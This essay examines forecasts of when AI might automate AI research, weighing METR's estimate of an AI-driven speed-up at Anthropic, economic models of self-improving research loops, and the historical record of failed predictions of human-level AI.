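The model measures progress in *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. Someone has to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. At first the group used METR's time horizons for this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added other methods and said they preferred one based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the growth of the uplift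 minus 1. If the uplift is *u*₀ today and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast today and *d* is six months, it will make them nine times as fast in a year. The forecast extends this curve until the uplift is as large as would be expected from an automated coder.

In the model, AI's contribution to research then speeds up AI progress. Better coding agents let researchers run more experiments, the experiments yield better methods, and better methods raise effective compute. This produces AI with better *research taste*, which is skill at choosing what to try next, and that speeds up progress again. Some of this speedup comes before the automated coder arrives, but the model had predicted that it would still be small by now. In August 2026, even the model's most aggressive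 version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. They kept only the runs of their model that matched this figure, and compared the results with several simpler forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher:

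| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste | no | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | no | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | no | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures model, matched to the 1.7 speed-up | yes | February 2027 |

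The full model's date for a superhuman AI researcher is only five to seven months earlier than the date from the extension of research taste, a simplified version of the model. Part of that gap comes from the full model's higher estimate of how much research taste AI already has, so further self-improvement has surprisingly little effect on the date. It matters much more for later developments, because the group relies on the full model to forecast them.

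The authors all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The sceptics are right that anyone who expects this by then is relying on AI research speeding up a great deal more.

These dates also move a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave an even chance of a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. The biggest reason for the latest change was the METR report, which covers one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were a factor of 1.3 to 3.

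Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculate that if progress runs at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Disagreements of this size about the strength of self-improvement shift the forecast by a few years.

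### From a working week to a working year

A rough calculation shows how long AI would take to reach a time horizon of one working year if self-improvement never got any stronger. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. Those would take 28 months at the recent rate of four months per doubling, or 49 months at the average rate since 2019, which is seven months per doubling. For it to take a century, each doubling would have to last about 14 years.

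METR's newest figure, about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, reduces the number of doublings needed to fewer than six. Naam cites a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capability index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. A sceptic might prefer to start from a figure measured at a higher success rate, or from Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI. The table gives the wait from each starting point.

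| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | Doubling time needed for a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% success | 40 hours | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months | 18 years |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% success | 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months | 14 years |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% success | 4 hours | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months | 11 years |
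| OpenAI's agents on real work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 12.9 | 51 months | 90 months | 8 years |

Even the least favorable starting point gives seven and a half years at the slower rate. Naam would object that the horizon for real work is growing even more slowly. His evidence suggests this, but it covers only a few months.

The calculation assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Fithian found that equal multiples of task length weren't equally hard for short tasks, and there are too few very long tasks to check whether they are equally hard for those. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect companies to increase their training compute and research staff less quickly, which would slow progress unless help from AI made up for it.

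If the next doubling takes *d* months and each one after that takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T* = *d* × (*r*ⁿ − 1)/(*r* − 1) months.

If *d* is four months and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, seven doublings take 38 months instead of 28. For them to take a century, each would have to take about 2.4 times as long as the one before. The last alone would then take 58 years, which would effectively mean that the current approach had stopped working.

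### Help from AI in past trends

A sceptic can fairly reply that the calculation doesn't fully exclude self-improvement. Programmers at AI companies have used AI tools for years, so the trend already includes some help from AI, and extending it assumes that the help keeps growing. If growth in compute and staff slows, a forecaster who still expects a doubling every four months may be implicitly counting on AI to make up the difference.

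METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This gives a rough idea of how much AI's help matters. The Indian Express reports that human researchers were still in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant. If AI's help had made progress 1.7 times as fast throughout the period of four-month doublings, and all of that help then disappeared, each doubling would take 6.8 months and seven would take about four years.

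The result is almost the same as the seven-month column in the table. This adjustment probably subtracts too much for AI's help, because the faster trend began in 2024, when AI was much less useful to researchers, and other companies may have had less help from AI than Anthropic did. Removing that help from the forecast therefore probably delays a year-long horizon by at most about 20 months.

### Why a year-long horizon isn't human-level AI

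A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours could complete half of a set of technical projects that each take a person a year, but it might still be unable to do most people's jobs.

80,000 Hours points out that METR's original tasks are probably the kind that AI is best at, because training works best when a program can check the answers. The amount of such feedback seems to be the best predictor of where AI improves fastest. According to Newsroom America, this kind of training is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, because it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good.

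Epoch AI found the same pattern when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It had not sped up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models without outside tools on unusual machine-learning problems, a kind that companies hadn't focused on in training. Epoch AI could have missed a change on that test because it had only about a year of earlier data. Still, it warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

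This gap affects AI research too. As AI takes over the programming at AI companies, their staff spend more of their time on other work, including long, messy projects. 80,000 Hours thinks AI's performance on these projects could lag many years behind its performance in software engineering. If so, people could still be in charge of the research even when models have very long time horizons.

Even the AI Futures Project doesn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo's guess at the required horizon, for 80% success, fell from three years to one after he saw Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the date forward by only about six months. Converting a time horizon in software into ability at other jobs is harder, and nobody knows how to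 do it. The doubling example gives a date for one demanding technical milestone, and human-level AI could come well after it.

### Narayanan's exception for self-improvement

Narayanan treats self-improvement differently, as a possible exception to his view of AI as a normal technology, which he restated in July 2026. He was talking about how AI changes work and the economy, and "normal" for him includes a transformation as large as the industrial revolution, so the exception is not a claim that human-level AI needs self-improvement.

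Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly end human work, because a milestone belongs to the first of four stages. According to AI as Normal Technology, researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with them, and then whole organisations adapt. In software engineering, for example, the models became useful to most programmers only through coding agents, and programmers then had to learn how to use those agents for serious work. Narayanan thinks the final stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

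He compares it with the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their central steam engines with electric power, expecting a large gain in efficiency, but didn't get one. The gains came after they realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and the whole process took about 40 years.

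The comparison is persuasive for the AI agents of 2026, which need people to arrange work around their weaknesses, but less so for human-level AI. Unlike an electric motor, an AI that could do nearly every cognitive task as well as a skilled person could read instructions, ask what to do, and join an office much as a new employee does. Companies would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and laws and customers might hold them back, so Narayanan could be right that the change would take decades after human-level AI arrived.

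## Can AI speed up its own development enough to matter?

AI already helps people build AI. Researchers disagree about how much this speeds up progress and whether the speedup grows as the systems improve. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described requires a feedback loop that strengthens with each cycle. A weaker loop would only make human-level AI arrive somewhat sooner, and critics have offered several arguments that the loop must be weak.

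### Environments, complexity and lumps

François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that people keep most of what they know outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that people with extremely high IQs rarely have equally extreme achievements because their circumstances also limit them, and that a machine with a better brain would run into the same limits.

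This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could become enormously powerful just by thinking in isolation. It applies less to an AI agent inside an AI company, which can use the company's code, the published literature and many thousands of processors. Ability also matters a great deal within a single environment, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to program.

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since it produces computers and instruments that help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he said scientific output has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially. He argued that this is because each field's discoveries get harder, larger groups are harder to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

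The trend is real, but the comparison leaves out the fact that better AI adds directly to the supply of researchers. A better telescope helps astronomers without producing more of them, because their number depends on births, schools and budgets. Chollet could correctly answer that artificial researchers will also find each discovery harder than the last. The outcome then depends on whether the added researchers outweigh the added difficulty.

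Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that science faces a "complexity brake", because the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They applied this mainly to the brain, since they believed that nobody could write human-level software without first understanding human thought in detail. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor they were criticising, replied that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, which limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be.

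Engineers have since given a more convincing reply by training neural networks to write, translate and program without a detailed theory of how people do these things. The brake may still slow down work that requires understanding, such as finding out why a model fails, but the history of language models shows that a field can advance a long way without that understanding.

If Robin Hanson is right that progress comes mostly in small steps, no single project is likely to find one trick that puts its AI far ahead of everyone else's. This is a serious problem for scenarios in which a small project's AI takes over the world within days. But AI can still speed up its own development. If it helps thousands of researchers find small improvements twice as fast, the rate of progress can double without any breakthrough. Hanson expects the economy to double every few months once machines can replace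 workers, so he can't think that small advances rule out fast growth.

### When the loop sustains itself

Economists have a standard way to weigh extra research effort against the growing difficulty of discoveries. Let *A* be the capability of AI, measured for example by how much AI work a company gets from a given set of processors. It grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *R*^*λ*.

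Here d*A*/d*t* is the increase in capability per year, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. Doubling *R* multiplies annual progress by 2^*λ*, which is about 1.5 when *λ* is 0.6. This multiplier is usually less than 2 because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With effort held constant, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^*β*, which is about 1.4 when *β* is 0.5.

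Now suppose AI supplies the effort. If better methods make AI twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many copies on the same processors, so *R* grows in step with *A*. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and each doubling takes

2^(*β*−*λ*)

times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if *λ* is larger than *β*, or in other words if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1. The table assumes that *β* is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes a year.

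| Who supplies the research effort | *λ* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| AI | 0.5 | the same | 10 years |
| AI | 0.35 | 11% longer | 17 years |
| A fixed number of people | any | 41% longer | 75 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. That can't happen, so the formula must stop working at some point, probably because of physical limits. The last row, the only one that comes anywhere near a century, is also unrealistic, since companies have kept hiring people and buying processors.

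A ratio below 1 doesn't make the loop useless either. Suppose companies also keep adding processors at a steady rate, and run AI researchers on all of them. Progress then settles at a constant pace, which is

1 / (1 − *λ*/*β*)

times as fast as it would be if research effort grew only with the number of processors. At a ratio of 0.7 that is 3.3 times as fast, permanently, with no explosion. A sceptic can be right that the loop won't run away and still badly underestimate how fast AI will progress.

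### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case that the ratio is too low. He thinks the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, but that the evidence mostly shows diminishing returns. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and processors will eventually reach physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have produced only modest gains at tasks such as chess.

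Thorstad relies partly on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This finding is less discouraging for self-improvement than it looks, because density grew much faster than research effort. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled more than 20 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which makes *λ*/*β* about 5.

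The same economists' figures give a ratio of only about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated a ratio of a little over 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, just too low for a self-sustaining loop. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden chose a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

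| What is improving | Published or implied ratio *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
| The American economy as a whole | about 0.3 |
| Stockfish | a little over 0.8 |
| AI software | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Chip density | about 5 |

None of these figures directly measures AI research. Chip density isn't a measure of research ability, Stockfish is one small project, and the range for AI software includes values at which the feedback loop would fade and values at which it would accelerate sharply. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the ratio to be above 1, but diminishing returns alone don't show that it's below 1, because the formula already includes them as *β*.

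### Waiting for processors

Another objection is that testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes processors that the company could use for something else. With a thousand times as many researchers and no extra processors, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The table shows how much faster research goes if labour and computing start out equally important and AI then multiplies only the labour.

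| Can labour replace computing? | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly well | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| Poorly | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| Not at all | no faster | no faster |

The first row uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, a common assumption in economics, under which the speed-up in research here is the square root of the increase in labour. The second assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means research can never go more than twice as fast, however many workers join. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which assumption is closer to the truth, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could replace computing fairly easily, but another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments researchers need to run, implied that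 it couldn't.

Researchers can work around a shortage of processors by choosing experiments more carefully, finding faults in their code before a long run, or testing an idea on a small model first. With more efficient methods, each experiment also needs less computing power. But some effects appear only in large models, so researchers still have to run tests on large models to study them.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. If better methods supply half of normal growth, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because growth from compute stays at its usual rate. If they supply two-thirds, they have to improve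 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so she squares the range, under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, to get a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and her final guess is about tenfold. She stresses that this means each researcher doing ten days' work in one, which is worth much more than a team ten times the size.

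So a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress. This supports much of what sceptics say about diminishing returns and scarce processors. But if AI really has doubled progress at an AI company, these obstacles didn't prevent it.

### Measuring AI's share of the work

The share of a company's research that AI does is one measure of its contribution, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI may also help with the remaining 74%, or smaller, because researchers may give AI many minor jobs that nobody would have bothered to do before.

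Asking staff has similar problems. In informal emoji polls on the workplace chat service Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but that may be a coincidence, and METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

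A survey published in May by METR (2026) gives good reasons for such caution. It asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who writes ten scripts instead of three may not have needed the other seven. People also estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

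That same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the wording and answer options were poor, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research.

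Experiments can correct for people's misjudgements of how much AI speeds them up, but they have become harder to run. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models probably did speed programmers up. The result is hard to trust because some programmers refused to take part or held back some of their tasks. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the data showed, and now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

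Naam points out a different bias in benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Real research is messier, and he reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that AI is far weaker at research than benchmarks suggest.

None of this rules out a substantial speed-up. A researcher who can delegate the engineering but not the judgement will still finish sooner if engineering took up much of the time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them.

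### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that the company now makes progress about twice as fast. METR staff examined training records, benchmark scores and forecasts for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

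Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, rather than from its public release. This matters because Anthropic was using models that outsiders had never seen. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, METR then compared how fast the models' scores rose before and after October 2025.

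The scores rose as much in the past year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The confidence interval around METR's main estimate of 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4.

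The lower figure supports Naam's argument that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can copy published methods and hire people who know the unpublished ones, but it can't keep gaining that way once it has caught up. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make even an ordinary pace afterward look fast.

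METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is subjective and less certain than the finding that there was an acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share. Applying the 80% to the main estimate gives the speed-up of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used, but only 1.3 with the lower figure of 1.4.

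Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that a full account would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

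Anthropic had an obvious interest in looking successful because it was about to sell shares to the public. But it also had a reason to play down the acceleration, because its safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling of its pace. METR reached its own conclusions, though its staff who worked on the assessment didn't all agree. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic sped up, but to be much less sure that it doubled its pace.

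### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Two months later METR published an estimate of about a twofold speedup. The findings differ slightly, mostly because the two organizations used different models and baselines.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
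| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, November | about 1.9 |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The public models alone would leave that view open.

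The two also used different baselines. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company meets if progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, but by 12 in its best stretch, and now rises by 19. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast as the earlier average and about 1.6 times as fast as the best stretch.

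Even without those differences, 1.9 is less than 2, and a year of data can't show much about whether a pace is sustained. Anthropic's September statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers a misleading impression of how close the company was. The private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two and said that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

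METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks it already has.

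The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Does a doubling mean the loop is running away?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the pace can't show whether it is compounding. Under the growth formula, a loop with a ratio of 0.5, far too low for an explosion, would eventually double the pace of progress and keep it there. A loop with a ratio above 1 would also double the pace, but would then keep accelerating.

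AI's help may also reach a limit. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as fast, which at first doubles the pace of progress, and then gets no better at helping them. New ideas keep getting harder to find, so the pace falls back towards normal. With *β* at 0.5, the total gain is a permanent lead of two doublings. If a doubling normally takes a year, human-level AI arrives two years earlier than it otherwise would.

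Earlier in 2026, it was reasonable to think that no feedback loop had started. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought a feedback loop was a less likely explanation for that spring's jump than some others. One alternative was that the jump came from a much larger model, since Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Anthropic could make such a jump once without being able to repeat it every few months. METR later found that training compute wasn't growing faster than before, which counts against repeated jumps of this kind but not against a single one.

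Cunningham and colleagues also estimated in 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Their estimate and METR's can both be right, because AI can double the pace of research even if the research still depends on human judgement. But METR saw early signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR found no bottleneck in methods, data or computing that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its staff changed their minds about this several times during the 11 weeks and say they aren't confident in the conclusion. Zvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, the part an outsider would need most to estimate the ratio.

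Later models should make the answer clearer. If the feedback loop is accelerating, each generation of models should raise the pace of progress again, from 2 to perhaps 3 and then 5 times the old rate. If it isn't, the speed-up should level off, or shrink as the easy ideas run out. METR's data cover one year at one company, which is too little to distinguish between these outcomes.

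## How have predictions that advanced AI was near turned out?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI for about seventy years, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Sceptics treat this record as a reason to doubt current forecasts. They are taking an *outside view*, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. This argument depends on an accurate record, and some of the most quoted failed predictions look different in the original texts.

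### The founders' forecasts

Histories of AI usually begin with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They were far too optimistic in expecting "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a single summer, but they gave no date for human-level AI.

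In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded that the 1955 Dartmouth proposal would have looked to a reader at the time like the most reliable estimate available. The group behind it was as expert as anyone at the time, and included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the IBM 701 computer. They had also divided the problem into parts and knew about several of the difficulties. But the 701 had only about nine kilobytes of memory, and the group seems to have assumed that whatever people find easy would be easy for machines. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder.

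Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, was more specific. In November 1957 he gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
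- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

Simon also said that machines would handle the whole range of problems that people handle, but he gave no date more specific than "in a visible future". People who remember him promising human-level AI by 1967 are combining the two statements. He also warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he was describing, one of which could tell the letter O from the letter A.

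IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the speech rather than within the ten Simon had predicted. The date for the theorem depends on which theorems count as important. Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons.

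Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), but he first published it in a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage companies. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser went back to the original and doubted that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as work on rough ground, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

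Simon could expect people to have jobs in 1980 and still believe that machines would be able to do all of them, because comparative advantage depends on what each side does relatively well. If a machine is ten times as fast as a person at accounts but only twice as fast at cleaning, it can still make sense to give the person the cleaning. Simon's economic forecast was much better than his technical one. Langlois thought that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide the work had held up remarkably well (*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, 2002).

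I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, gave dates for advanced AI more often than anyone else, and his dates kept changing. The table shows the clearest forecasts from this period.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work that people can do | 1980 |
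| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems in science | 1978 |
| Minsky | 1967 | Researchers have substantially solved the problem of AI | within a generation |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | 1984–2004 |

Only the chess forecast has clearly come true, thirty years late. People tend to leave out a condition of Good's 1959 forecast. His range applied only if somebody built the artificial brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Good was one of the most optimistic people in the field, and he still accepted that it might take more than a century.

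### The remark in Life magazine

The most extreme of the famous forecasts, which may have been invented, appeared in a November 1970 Life magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would be a genius a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this somewhat wishful and commonly suggested fifteen years.

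According to Muehlhauser, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when the article appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. He later said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said Darrach described the robot, Shakey, hurrying from office to office, though the team was changing computers during his visit and never showed it working. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months by itself.

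These errors make Darrach an unreliable source, but they don't prove that Minsky never said anything similar. Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky giving that estimate is from 1981, so it may describe what he believed after the optimism had faded. The sentence Minsky published in 1967, which the table includes, is a reliable example of his overconfidence.

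### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser found that early AI researchers were too optimistic, but that people exaggerate how optimistic they were and how many of them shared the mistake. The excess optimism was greatest from 1956 to about 1973. Most publications from those years contain no prediction of when human-level AI would arrive, and researchers with long timelines may have had less reason to write them down.

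Some prominent contemporaries weren't persuaded. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, gave a lecture on the limits of early AI programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky added that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Shannon, despite having signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

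The best evidence on ordinary researchers comes from Donald Michie, a British computer scientist. He published a survey in 1973 of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

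Nearly three-quarters therefore expected to wait more than twenty years. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who wrote that almost all of them did. The two accounts are consistent if most of the 27% answered "twenty years" rather than something shorter, and Grace describes the answers as roughly divided between 20, 50 and more.

Human-level AI hasn't arrived in the fifty-odd years since, so the largest group was right. The median answer was between 20 and 50 years, so the typical researcher was wrong, but much less wrong than Simon. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from Michie's figures that experts who choose to publish a forecast may hold different views from the rest of their field. The famous failed predictions come from people who volunteered a date, and journalists or historians then chose the most striking ones.

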